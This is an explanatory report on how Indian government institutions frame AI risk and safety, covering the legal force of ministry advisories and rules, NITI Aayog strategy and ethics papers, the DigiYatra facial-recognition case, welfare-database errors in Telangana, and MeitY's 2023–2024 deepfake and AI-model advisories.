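# How Indian state institutions frame AI risk and safety

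## Who speaks for the Indian state on AI risk, and with what authority?

India has no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI) and, as of early December 2026, no statute specific to it. Several parts of the central government describe the dangers of AI, each within its own remit: the information technology (IT) ministry, a policy think tank, the government's chief scientist, a cybersecurity agency, the central bank, the defence ministry and the diplomats. Their documents differ widely in legal force. Some can cause a company to lose its immunity from lawsuits, while others are not binding. They also become outdated quickly. In November 2025 the national framework on AI stated that India did not need a separate AI law; by July 2026 the top civil servant at the IT ministry thought it was time for one.

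### The institutions

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) give the fullest official account of who is responsible for what. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released this non-binding national framework (the "2025 Guidelines") on 5 November 2025. The 2025 Guidelines describe MeitY as the "nodal" ministry, meaning the one that leads for the whole government, with responsibility for both the adoption and the regulation of AI. The same officials therefore promote the technology and police it. MeitY drafts the rules for online platforms, sends companies advisories (notices of how it reads their duties under existing law) and runs the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI funding programme.

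NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, advises but cannot regulate. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of the framework, describes NITI Aayog as the anchor institution for the national AI strategy. It has influence through its ideas and its people, including two fellows, Debjani Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty, who sat on the committee that wrote the 2025 Guidelines.

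The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, has no regulatory power either, though his office convenes those who do. He chaired the advisory group, set up in 2023, whose sub-committee wrote the first draft of the Guidelines, and he unveiled the final version (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The drafters wanted him to chair a new group to coordinate across ministries. The government created such a body, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), in April 2026.

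Two institutions have narrower remits but stronger powers. CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, handles cyber incidents under the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act). Its 2022 directions require organisations to report a cybersecurity incident within six hours and to keep their logs for 180 days. They apply to AI systems inside cloud services, financial technology or critical infrastructure as they do to any other software. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, supervises lenders. Its 2016 cybersecurity framework for banks and its 2022 digital lending guidelines both apply to AI that a bank uses, for instance to score borrowers. In August 2025 a Reserve Bank committee also published seven principles for AI in finance, which it called sutras. The national framework, the 2025 Guidelines, took its vocabulary from these principles and adapted them for the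 whole economy.

The Ministry of External Affairs speaks for India abroad, at AI summits and in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The role of the Ministry of Defence, which buys and fields AI for the armed forces, is less clear. Ravindran and colleagues list lethal autonomous weapons among the threats to national security but leave the defence ministry out of both their institutional table and the proposed coordinating group. Military AI thus falls largely outside the civilian framework, and readers can infer little about what the armed forces may do from a statement about "India's AI guidelines".

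### Six kinds of document

The documents these bodies produce fall into a rough order of legal force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it can compel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | Courts and authorities enforce it against everyone it covers | IT Act, 2000; Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 |
| Rules under a statute | The central government, using a power in the statute | They bind, provided they stay within that power | IT Rules, 2021, as amended in February 2026 |
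| Advisory | A ministry | On most readings nothing by itself; it points to duties that already exist | MeitY's AI advisory of 1 March 2024 |
| Guideline | A ministry or an expert committee | Voluntary compliance | The 2025 Guidelines |
| Strategy paper | Usually NITI Aayog | Nothing; it is advice to the government | The national AI strategy |
| Diplomatic statement | The Ministry of External Affairs or the head of government | A political commitment to other states, with no duty on companies | A summit declaration |

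A document's title is a poor guide to its place in this order. The IT Rules are binding even though their full title, the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, includes the word "guidelines". The central bank's digital lending guidelines also bind lenders, because banking law backs them, whereas the report with the seven sutras only contains recommendations from a committee the bank appointed. A more useful test is whether the issuer can point to a power that Parliament gave it. CERT-In's directions meet that test and have the same standing as rules. The 2025 Guidelines do not claim such a power. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) described them as principle-based rather than prescriptive, with enforcement left to the sectoral regulators.

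India still has no law specific to AI, so the top row of the table is empty. S. Krishnan, the secretary (senior civil servant) of MeitY, told reporters in early July 2026 that existing law had sufficed so far but that a separate AI law might now be needed. He also indicated the limits of his authority, saying that the ministry can prepare draft legislation but declining to predict when a law might emerge (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). His minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further in October, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for legislation (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). On 8 October he promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, when MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models to explain the delay (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments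 in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). A consultation paper comes before a bill, and a bill before an Act, so the minister's statements create no legal duties yet.

### Why a stern advisory may bind less than a mild rule

The answer depends on section 79 of the IT Act, which protects an "intermediary", a company that stores or transmits material on behalf of others, from liability for unlawful content its users post. To qualify for this protection, known as safe harbour, the company must not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify it, and it must exercise due diligence. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* explains that the 2021 IT Rules spell out what due diligence means. A platform that breaks a rule can therefore lose safe harbour and face claims or prosecution over its users' posts.

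The Indian government's 2024 demand for prior approval of some AI systems was stricter than its 2026 labelling rule but had no comparable penalty behind it. MeitY made the demand in an advisory on 1 March 2024, which cited no law giving the ministry this power, as Tech Policy Press observed in *The many questions about India's new AI advisory*. Within weeks both Vaishnaw and his deputy, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had confirmed that the advisory was not binding, according to the law firm JSA (2024); Chandrasekhar added that it was meant for large platforms and that start-ups needed no approval. The labelling rule is part of the February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules, which among other things requires platforms to label AI-generated content and attach traceable metadata to it. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that a platform in breach of the rules loses its section 79 protection, according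 to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

In practice, the gap between advisories and binding rules is narrower than the law suggests. Mondaq's *From safe harbour to command-and-control* describes advisories as legally ambiguous, with platforms complying to manage their risk though no provision required them to. A company with a large Indian business has reasons to go along with the ministry that writes its rules. Where an advisory correctly restates an existing duty, a firm that ignores it breaks the underlying rule. Advisories are also good evidence of what officials worry about, and IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* suggests treating them that way.

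MeitY has tried to make its advisories binding. Draft rule 3(4), published on 30 March 2026, would require intermediaries to comply with any written advisory, direction, code of practice or guideline that the ministry issues to interpret or carry out the platform rules. Compliance would form part of due diligence under section 79. MeitY's notice, *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), called the changes "clarificatory and procedural in nature". That description is hard to reconcile with the earlier position, under which platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, as ThePrint pointed out in *Comply or lose safe harbour*. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) objected more sharply that platforms would have to obey executive documents in place of court orders or government notifications.

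The draft does limit advisories, each of which would have to name its legal basis, define whom it covers and stay consistent with the Act. The March 2024 advisory would have failed the first requirement because it named no legal basis for its central demand. The rule was not in force as of 22 August 2026, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) cites an official as saying that the ministry might bring it in separately from the other amendments. MeitY still issues advisories of the older kind. One, reported on 2 December 2026 in Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), calls on platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices.

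The mechanism also depends on the threat of withdrawing safe harbour, which a chatbot developer may never have had. Ravindran and colleagues thought safe harbour would not cover many systems that generate or modify content. The government left the question open in July 2026, when it told Parliament that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on the service it provides and the functions it performs. A developer outside the definition would be liable for its system's output under ordinary civil and criminal law, but the platform rules, and any advisory based on them, would have little effect on it.

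### Four questions to ask of a document

A statement's legal force shows how binding it is, but not what it treats as dangerous. That depends on its framing, which is the choice of which harms to name, whom to identify as their victims and causes, and what remedy to propose.

In his signed preface to the 2025 Guidelines, Sood contrasts the promise of AI with its "inherent risks", including deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people), misinformation, algorithmic bias and threats to national security. He presents the Guidelines as a framework that balances innovation with accountability and progress with safety.

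Three of the four harms Sood names concern what people see online or how an automated system treats them, and the fourth concerns the state. He doesn't say who suffers them, but presumably it is the person in the fake video, the audience it deceives, the applicant whom a biased system turns down, and the nation. Nor does he hold any developer, platform or foreign government responsible. In his account, deepfakes "spread" and the risks are inherent in the technology. His remedy is a balance, which leaves room for safeguards but rules out treating safety as a goal that overrides growth.

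A single sentence is weak evidence of what Indian officials think. This one doesn't mention people losing control of AI systems, but the body of the same document lists loss of control as one of six categories of risk, so the omission doesn't show that officials dismiss the idea. In the foreword on the next page, Krishnan, writing for MeitY, identifies a different "critical challenge", which is that a few global players hold most of the world's computing power, data and models. In his account, this concentration harms countries without those resources, and the remedy is public investment in India's own capacity.

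### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified in 2024 may not qualify now.

Misuse means using a working AI system to do harm, for example by cloning someone's voice to commit fraud. The 2025 Guidelines use the term "malicious uses", which also covers attacks on AI systems, such as deliberately corrupting a model's training data.

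Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The Guidelines give the example of high-speed trading software, which acts too fast for a human supervisor to intervene and so needs automatic circuit breakers. Researchers who worry about frontier models use the same term for a much larger problem, a capable system that resists correction, so readers can confuse the two meanings.

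Digital public infrastructure is the Indian government's term for state-backed digital systems that other services build on, such as Aadhaar for identity, UPI for payments and DigiLocker for official documents. Officials see these systems as a way to deliver AI cheaply and to govern it, because designers can build legal requirements, such as consent to data sharing, into the systems themselves. They call this the techno-legal approach.

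### India as user and producer

India has more than 1.4 billion people, and most of them are within reach of AI services. *Democratising AI in India*, an official background paper published by the Press Information Bureau on 10 February 2026, says 5G networks cover 85 per cent of the population. It also counts over 6 million workers in the "technology and AI ecosystem", but that category is broad enough to include the whole software industry, so the figure shows how many people depend on software for their living, not how many build AI. Bhashini, the government's translation and speech platform, supports more than 36 languages. This variety matters for safety because, as Ravindran and colleagues note, developers cannot judge whether a system is fair in Indian conditions without representative Indian data to test it on.

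India's position as a producer is weaker. According to the same paper, the country hosts nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but only 3 per cent of its data-centre capacity. The IndiaAI Mission has gathered more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and rents them out at 65 rupees an hour, about a third of the average global price. It has also selected 12 start-ups to build Indian models. But the advanced chips come from foreign suppliers, a dependence that a 760-billion-rupee semiconductor programme is meant to reduce. The programme had approved ten projects by December 2025. Some of the largest new data centres will belong to American firms, including a 15-billion-dollar Google hub in Visakhapatnam.

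The most capable models that Indians use also come from abroad, which limits the remedies available to an Indian regulator. It can act on what a platform shows users in India, how a bank in Mumbai uses a model and whether a company reports a breach. It has far less control over how a laboratory in California trains the model or whether that laboratory keeps selling to India.

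## What did the government's planners see as the main danger?

NITI Aayog began writing about AI in 2018. In its economic papers, the main danger is that India will adopt the technology too slowly. Its papers on "responsible AI" describe other dangers, including some that the state could cause. Economists at the finance ministry have worried about how adoption will affect workers. These papers are not binding, but they explain at length what officials hoped AI would do for India and what they thought could go wrong.

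### A strategy for a late starter

In the 2018 budget speech, the finance minister assigned NITI Aayog to set up a national AI programme. NITI Aayog published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that June, with the slogan "AI for All". The planners wanted India to use AI for social needs as well as profit, then export what worked. India would be a "garage" where companies built products for other developing economies.

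The planners chose five sectors where they thought private companies, left alone, would not deliver what society needed: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. Agriculture is the clearest case. The consultancy McKinsey had placed it in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the value AI might create. The planners saw this as a possible reason why private investors had stayed away, and as an argument for the state to step in.

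The strategy's summary lists five barriers to adoption:

- too little expertise in AI research and its application
- poor access to usable data
- high costs and low awareness
- weak privacy and security, including a lack of formal rules on making data anonymous
- too little collaboration

The planners include privacy on this list because a lack of it limits the use of AI. In their healthcare example, hospitals cannot use AI widely because of concern about patient data and because hospital chains do not share records. A later chapter on ethics, privacy and security gives more space to the patients whose records might leak.

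The planners thought a country that waited a few years to produce a strategy was unlikely to catch up. They also hoped to exploit a "late-movers' advantage", since India could be late to invent AI and still be early to use it. They conceded that India was some distance from producing pioneering AI of its own. A count based on LinkedIn profiles found that 386 of the world's 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates were in India, and leading researchers told the planners that fewer than 50 people there were doing serious work in the field.

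The ethics chapter covers biased data, systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, the collection of personal data without consent, and who is responsible for damage. NITI Aayog pointed out that human officials and judges are biased too, and suggested that algorithms might do better. It still wanted AI tools held to "much higher standards for privacy and protection" than people. Its remedies included a data protection law, rules for individual sectors, ethics councils at new research centres and more research into making AI decisions explainable.

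The planners' proposals on liability tended to favour developers. They suggested a negligence test instead of strict liability, which makes a company pay for damage even if it was not careless. A safe harbour would protect developers who had taken proper steps to design, test and monitor a product, and courts would not hear claims based on "speculative damage or a fear of future damages". The planners' model was aviation, which became safe because investigators studied every crash and the industry then changed its practice. That approach suits harms that are frequent, visible and small enough to learn from, but it would do little about a harm that was irreversible the first time it happened. The planners did not discuss harms of that kind. They reported that expert opinion mostly held general AI, able to handle a wide range of tasks, to be a long way off, though they also listed it as a possible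 research subject for the new centres.

Within days, researchers at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, responded to the strategy. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) welcomed it as a step towards a full AI policy. They also found it inadequate on privacy, ethics, fairness, accessibility and accountability, according to a summary of the commentary. In later comments to NITI Aayog, the Centre objected in particular to the garage idea, arguing that without a law on the use of AI, Indian citizens could become "guinea pigs for AI-driven solutions". The strategy partly supports this reading, since it recommends India to the world's companies as a "perfect 'playground'" for developing products.

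### Principles drawn from the Constitution

NITI Aayog returned to ethics in February 2021 with the first part of its *Approach Document for India*, which covers only "narrow AI", meaning systems built to solve specific problems. It expressly excludes artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, so it does not show how the planners viewed the risk of losing control over very capable models.

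Within that limit they sorted risks into two groups. "Systems considerations" are harms to people who are subject to a particular system's decisions, and they usually come from choices about design and deployment. The planners identified seven:

1. Developers may not understand a system well enough to deploy it safely.
2. People affected by a decision may be unable to learn the reason for it.
3. A system may treat similar people differently because of caste, sex, religion or another trait.
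4. A wrong decision may cut someone off from a service or benefit.
5. Nobody may be clearly accountable for an error.
6. A system may expose personal data.
7. Attackers may manipulate it.

"Societal considerations" are the wider effects of using AI at all, including on people who never deal with the system. The category contains only two: job losses and malicious use (chiefly psychological profiling for propaganda).

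The planners illustrated the first item, the least obvious, with an experiment in which an image classifier seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. Researchers found that it was relying on the background of each photograph and ignoring the animal. It passed its tests because the test photographs had the same link between animal and background, and it would have failed on photographs without that link. Software that a hospital or welfare office buys because of its accuracy score could fail in the same way.

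Almost all the examples of harm come from abroad: an Amazon recruitment tool that preferred men, a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in Arizona, and the American facial recognition company Clearview AI. The main exception is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, 562,455 of them Indian. Indian systems mostly appear as successes, such as a network of 1,100 cameras that monitored crowd density at the 2019 Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. NITI Aayog offered the network as an example of large-scale AI and did not discuss what else the cameras might record.

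The planners derived seven principles from these considerations: safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection and reinforcement of positive human values. Most of them resemble principles published in other countries. The planners grounded the principles in India's Constitution, citing the right to equality (Article 14), the bans on discrimination (Articles 15 and 16), the right to life (Article 21), from which the courts have derived a right to privacy, and the state's duty to reduce inequality (Article 38).

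They also relied on "constitutional morality", a doctrine the Supreme Court used in *Navtej Johar*, its 2018 ruling that decriminalised gay sex. Under this doctrine, constitutional values prevail over popular morality when the two conflict, which protects minorities from the majority. This is in tension with the seventh principle, that AI should not disturb "social harmony in community relationships", because a majority may well feel that a minority's lawful speech disturbs harmony. The planners did not say which principle should then prevail, although their account of constitutional morality would favour the minority.

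Most fundamental rights in India's constitution protect people against the state, so a framework built on them ought to treat government departments as possible wrongdoers from the start. The 2021 paper partly does this. It warns that a wrong decision by a system that identifies welfare recipients can deprive people of benefits the state guarantees them, and that an error in identifying criminals can deprive someone of their fundamental rights.

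### From principles to practice

The second part of NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India*, published in August 2021, set out how to apply the principles and proposed that regulation depend on risk. Where a system was likely to cause harm or could violate fundamental rights, the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practices mandatory. Where the risk was low, companies could regulate themselves. Where the risk was unknown, regulators could allow a trial under controlled conditions, known as a sandbox, and monitor the results.

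The planners proposed leaving existing regulators in charge of their own sectors, which they thought would avoid conflicting rules. A new, independent and multidisciplinary Council for Ethics and Technology would advise these regulators and write model guidelines. AIGEG, the coordinating body the government set up nearly five years later, is made up of ministries instead.

The proposal that bore most directly on the state would require any public body buying an AI system to demand responsible practices from the supplier. NITI Aayog reasoned that because government programmes are so large, this would raise trust in AI generally. The idea is practical because a department can write conditions into a contract without waiting for a new law. But it covers only what the state buys, and citizens would not necessarily gain a claim against the department, even though the contract gives the department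 one against its supplier.

Part 1 had already described a contract of this kind. The National Health Authority, which runs a public health insurance scheme, uses AI to flag suspicious claims from hospitals. A flag never stops a patient's treatment. The reasons for it go to a state anti-fraud unit, which investigates, and the hospital isn't paid until the unit has settled its queries. The burden of a mistake therefore falls on the hospital, which can usually bear a delay, rather than on the patient. When the authority chose a supplier, it gave 8 per cent of the marks for the ability to learn from feedback and reduce false alarms. Part of the supplier's payment depended on how many flagged cases proved to be real fraud.

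Even so, the planners often argued for ethics in Part 2 on the grounds that it would help adoption. They wrote that lack of trust had kept AI out of various sectors and that the absence of ethical rules was a key barrier to its use. But they also identified features of India that could make harm worse, including inequality, low awareness of the technology and the large population.

### DigiYatra, the airport test case

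The planners applied their principles to facial recognition. NITI Aayog's discussion paper *Responsible AI for All* (2022), written with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi think tank, examined DigiYatra. This civil aviation ministry programme lets air passengers use their faces in place of paper documents. Passengers enrol through an app that keeps the travel credential on their own phones. Airport cameras then check each passenger's face against the enrolled image, which engineers call one-to-one matching. One-to-many matching, which police use to find a face in a crowd, compares each person with a whole database and makes more mistakes.

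The paper says that use of the technology should be voluntary and based on consent, and that efficiency alone should not justify it. DigiYatra's policy met these standards fairly well, at least as written. Under the policy, passengers could still show documents to a security officer, and airports were to delete facial data 24 hours after a flight left.

NITI Aayog still found gaps in the policy, which did not make clear when other personal information, or facial data held elsewhere, would be deleted. The policy allowed passengers' data to go to cab operators and other businesses with their consent, and the planners wanted that consent to be a separate, active choice. They opposed letting the head of a family enrol a spouse or adult dependants. They asked for independent audits of the algorithms and for the manual route to stay open in the long run, since many Indians have little access to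 digital services. If DigiYatra became compulsory, it would have to pass the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality that the Supreme Court set in *Puttaswamy*, its 2017 judgment on privacy. Kumar's *NITI Aayog calls for policy and legal reforms* highlights two broader proposals, liability for harm from facial recognition and an ethics committee on bias and accountability.

NITI Aayog was examining a programme it had been involved in. It had run the competition that invited companies to submit face-matching algorithms for DigiYatra, and the paper counts that competition among the programme's safeguards.

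The paper's official standing later fell. In April 2024 it reappeared as the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), with a disclaimer that NITI Aayog was not responsible for its findings or opinions. The text also changed slightly. The 2022 version notes that cameras can capture faces from a distance, "including through covert means", and has an annex heading on the threat to people who take no part in a facial recognition scheme. The 2024 version omits the quoted phrase and the heading. Both concerned people recorded without their agreement, the group that an opt-in system like DigiYatra is least likely to affect.

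### Jobs and informal workers

By 2025 NITI Aayog was writing mostly about growth and employment. *AI for Viksit Bharat*, published in September 2025 and named after the government's goal of a developed India by 2047, estimated that faster AI adoption across industries could add 500 to 600 billion dollars to GDP by 2035. The economy would reach about 6.6 trillion dollars that year if it grew at 5.7 per cent annually, and about 8.3 trillion if it grew at the government's target of 8 per cent. NITI Aayog attributed roughly a third of the difference to AI adoption, so the estimate measures a contribution towards a target and is not a forecast.

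*Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* followed in October 2025. It projected that employment in technology services could fall from 7.5–8 million people in 2023 to 6 million by 2031 if nothing changed, while the right policies could create up to 4 million new jobs within five years. The paper's argument rests on the gap between these scenarios, which makes inaction look more dangerous than AI. A companion paper that month, *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, dealt with India's 490 million informal workers, who have no formal contract or social security. It estimated that on present trends their average income would reach only about $6,000 a year by 2047, compared with the $14,500 it associated with a high-income country. The paper presents low productivity as the danger and AI tools for artisans, farmers and care workers as part of the solution.

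Consultancies and industry bodies supplied many of the estimates behind NITI Aayog's work. The 2018 strategy used Accenture's estimate that AI would raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035, which treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital. NITI Aayog thanked Accenture for a "special contribution" to the same document. Firms that sell AI services have an interest in high estimates of AI's value. The estimates may still be right, but they are better evidence of the planners' hopes than of AI's future effects.

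The finance ministry's Economic Survey, an annual review by the chief economic adviser's office, has been gloomier. The 2023–24 edition, published in July 2024, said that AI cast a "huge pall of uncertainty" over workers at every skill level. Alongside this warning, it estimated that India needed nearly 7.9 million new non-farm jobs a year until 2030, based on growth in the working-age population and the movement of workers out of farming. It also said that companies had a responsibility to use AI to assist workers and not simply to replace them.

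In January 2025 the next Survey devoted a chapter to labour and AI. It cited an Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad survey in which 68 per cent of white-collar employees expected AI to automate their jobs partly or fully within five years. These expectations are weak evidence of how many will lose their jobs. The Survey argued that AI's unreliability and cost gave the government time to build institutions for training and social protection, but that judgement quickly became outdated. The January 2026 edition favoured small models built for particular uses over a race to build the largest ones, and called for a body to coordinate AI policy with the needs of the labour market.

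### Was falling behind the largest risk?

One reading is that India's planners saw the greatest risk of AI as failing to adopt it, or depending on others for it. The first part is well supported by the 2018 warning about countries that wait, the treatment of privacy as a barrier to adoption, and the 2025 scenarios in which inaction leads to job losses. Even the 2021 papers regularly justify ethics by the trust it would create.

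Falling behind was the main danger in the papers about growth, but only one consideration among several in the papers about responsible use. In the facial recognition paper, NITI Aayog was willing to give up efficiency for consent. The February 2021 paper relies on rights that hold whether or not they help adoption. The Economic Surveys also treat rapid adoption as a possible cause of harm to workers.

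The second half of the claim, about dependence, is weaker for the early years. The 2018 planners wanted shared computing facilities in India and better reasons for doctoral students to stay. But they worked openly with foreign technology companies and were relaxed about corporate concentration. NITI Aayog wrote that large data sets might give some companies a lasting lead, but that this "does not necessarily negatively impact the consumer". The IT ministry's secretary was far more concerned about concentration in his foreword to the 2025 Guidelines. By then a handful of companies had a large lead, and dependence had become a central worry.

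### Harm by the state itself

Critics can fairly object that the government's planners wrote little about the harm its own AI might do, although the 2021 papers discuss wrongful exclusion from benefits and the 2022 paper discusses policing bluntly. The 2022 paper describes databases that may include anyone's face, collected without consent, and says that errors or bias in security uses may lead to "gross violations of a person's right to life and liberty". It cites a live facial recognition system in Surat and the police's use of the technology after protests.

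NITI Aayog then chose DigiYatra, an airport convenience scheme, as its test case. DigiYatra is voluntary and uses one-to-one matching. A passenger it fails to recognise has to join a queue, whereas someone whom police software misidentifies may go to jail. The planners thus tested their principles where they were easiest to satisfy. In 2018 they had listed face detection for the police among the products that an AI marketplace might supply, without any warning.

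The missing test might have found errors like those in the southern state of Telangana's welfare system. The state used a system called Samagra Vedika, which links government databases to build a profile of each household and flags those that seem too well off for subsidised food. An investigation by The Reporters' Collective, published by Al Jazeera in January 2024, found that the family of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost its ration card after the system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million cards between 2014 and 2019. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in the field, and officials restored 15,471 cards, or 7.5 per cent, among the first 205,734 requests they processed. Thousands of eligible households had therefore lost their cards, though the rate covers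 only people who asked for a review and does not separate software errors from clerical ones.

Telangana defended the system by saying it removed ineligible and duplicate recipients, which is a legitimate aim for a subsidy with a limited budget. NITI Aayog proposes human review of important decisions, but the 2021 paper acknowledges that officials may trust a machine too much to overrule it. The health insurance scheme was right to treat the patient first and investigate afterwards, whereas Bee's food was stopped before anyone had properly checked her case.

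Data protection law might have given people like her a remedy, but it exempts the state from many of its requirements. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the government use personal data to provide subsidies and other benefits without asking for fresh consent in many cases. It also lifts most duties from anyone who processes data to prevent, detect or investigate an offence, an exemption that covers much police use of facial recognition. Under section 17(2), the central government can exempt any state agency it names from the whole Act, on grounds such as national security and public order. The section does not require the exemption to be necessary or proportionate, although a court could still apply the *Puttaswamy* tests.

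Ministers defended these exemptions in 2023, saying they followed limits the Constitution already places on individual freedoms and that European data law also contains exemptions. For benefits, the government's November 2025 rules add some protection by requiring state bodies to collect only the data they need and make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate. Those duties were due to start in May 2027, 18 months after the rules appeared. They would apply to a ration-card database like Telangana's, but not to an agency that the central government had exempted under section 17(2).

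## What harms did the ministry's advisories and content rules target?

NITI Aayog could only recommend principles, but MeitY can put conditions on platforms. Its advisories and rules on AI since 2023 have mostly concerned material that reaches the public, such as faked footage, sexual images made without consent and a chatbot's answer about the prime minister. Opponents are challenging parts of the government's takedown system in several High Courts.

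### The deepfake advisories of 2023

In early November 2023, a deepfake video put the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on footage of another woman stepping into a lift. On 7 November, MeitY sent an advisory telling large social media platforms to make reasonable efforts to identify deepfakes and misinformation, and to remove them within 36 hours of a report. The ministry relied on existing law. The IT Rules required platforms to keep users from impersonating others, and the IT Act punished cheating by impersonation with up to three years in prison.

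Ministers soon described the problem in political terms as well. Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned about deepfakes later that month. On 23 November the IT minister, Vaishnaw, met the platforms and called deepfakes a new threat to democracy. He promised regulations within weeks, but they took more than two years.

MeitY sent another advisory in December 2023. JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* says it responded to deepfakes by requiring platforms to tell users which content the rules prohibit. Platforms had to show these warnings when users registered, logged in or uploaded something. Both advisories treated deepfakes as a problem of badly behaved users and slow platforms, and required little of the companies that built the software.

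### Two weeks of required permission

In February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been accused of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said the reply broke the IT Rules and several criminal provisions. Google said Gemini might not always be reliable on current events and political topics. Chandrasekhar rejected this defence and objected to companies experimenting on Indian users with products they admitted were unreliable.

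JSA identifies the Gemini row as one of the reasons for the 1 March advisory, whose wording reflected the dispute over reliability. Anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms to users on the Indian internet needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India", according to the text NDTV quoted. Providers also had to label the output as possibly wrong. In Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling*, the minister says the aim is that "nobody can escape accountability by apologising later."

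MeitY didn't define "under-testing" or "unreliable". It also gave no criteria for approval, no application procedure and no time limit for a decision. Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable", read literally, covered all of them, including models that Indian companies had already released.

Another clause, issued seven weeks before voting in a general election was due to begin, told platforms to ensure that their systems did not permit any bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections. A system that ranks or recommends anything has to treat some items differently from others, so a ban on "any" bias is impossible to meet as written, and MeitY did not say which differences counted as bias.

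Start-up founders objected quickly. *Advisory by MeitY on Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (Dhameliya, 2024) names Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, among the critics. They worried that a small company might have to wait for an official's approval before releasing each new model, while a large one could afford the lawyers. Within days, Chandrasekhar said that start-ups needed no approval, but the advisory did not include this exemption. He also defended the permission requirement as a kind of insurance, arguing that consumers would find it harder to sue a platform that had asked for permission and warned its users.

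On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory. The table sets out the main clauses of both texts.

| Clause | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share content that breaks the IT Rules or the IT Act | The same, with other laws in force added |
| Bias and elections | Systems must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process | Kept in substance |
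| Untested or unreliable models | Provider needs explicit government permission and must label the output as possibly wrong | No permission; the label is enough |
| Telling users about unreliability | A consent pop-up may do this | A pop-up or an equivalent method may do this |
| Terms of service | Platforms must warn users of the consequences of unlawful content, including loss of their accounts | Kept |
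| Synthetic text, audio and video that could deceive | Label or permanent metadata that can identify the tool and the first creator | Label or metadata that can identify the tool and anyone who later alters the content |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Start date | Immediate | Immediate |

Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI Usage by Platforms and Intermediaries* lists the wider definition of unlawful content among the key changes in the second advisory. That advisory was therefore stricter than the first in one respect, although most coverage focused on the permission clause.

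MeitY did not say publicly that the first advisory had been a mistake. In the new text, the ministry complained that companies were often negligent about their duties under the IT Rules, as LatestLY's *Govt Removes Permit Requirement for Untested AI Models* (2024) reported. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumed that industry concerns prompted the change. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* pointed to ambiguities in the earlier text. It also noted that the December 2023 advisory remained in place. According to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024), the ministry sent the replacement to eight large social media platforms, few of which were among the start-ups that had complained most loudly.

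MeitY dropped its demand for prior approval of models within a fortnight but kept its demands about what the models could output. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) took this as evidence that the government could adapt quickly. The outcome supports that reading, but if MeitY had consulted companies beforehand, it would probably have heard the same objections without alarming anyone.

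### Section 79 and the dispute over the ministry's power

The advisories threatened platforms with the loss of their safe harbour under section 79 of the IT Act. Section 79(3)(b) removes this protection if a platform learns that material on its service is being used for an unlawful act and fails to remove it quickly. In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed the clause by holding that a platform has the required knowledge only when it receives a court order or a government notification, and that the material must fall under Article 19(2) of the Constitution. That article lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, including public order, decency and defamation, but it does not list misinformation.

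The government also has a separate power to block content under section 69A. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) compares this power with section 79 notices. A section 69A order must rest on one of the grounds in that section, such as national security or public order, and a company that disobeys it commits a crime. A section 79 notice can concern any unlawful content, and a company may refuse it without committing an offence. But the company would then have to defend the post in court as if it had published the material itself, which few companies will do for a stranger's video.

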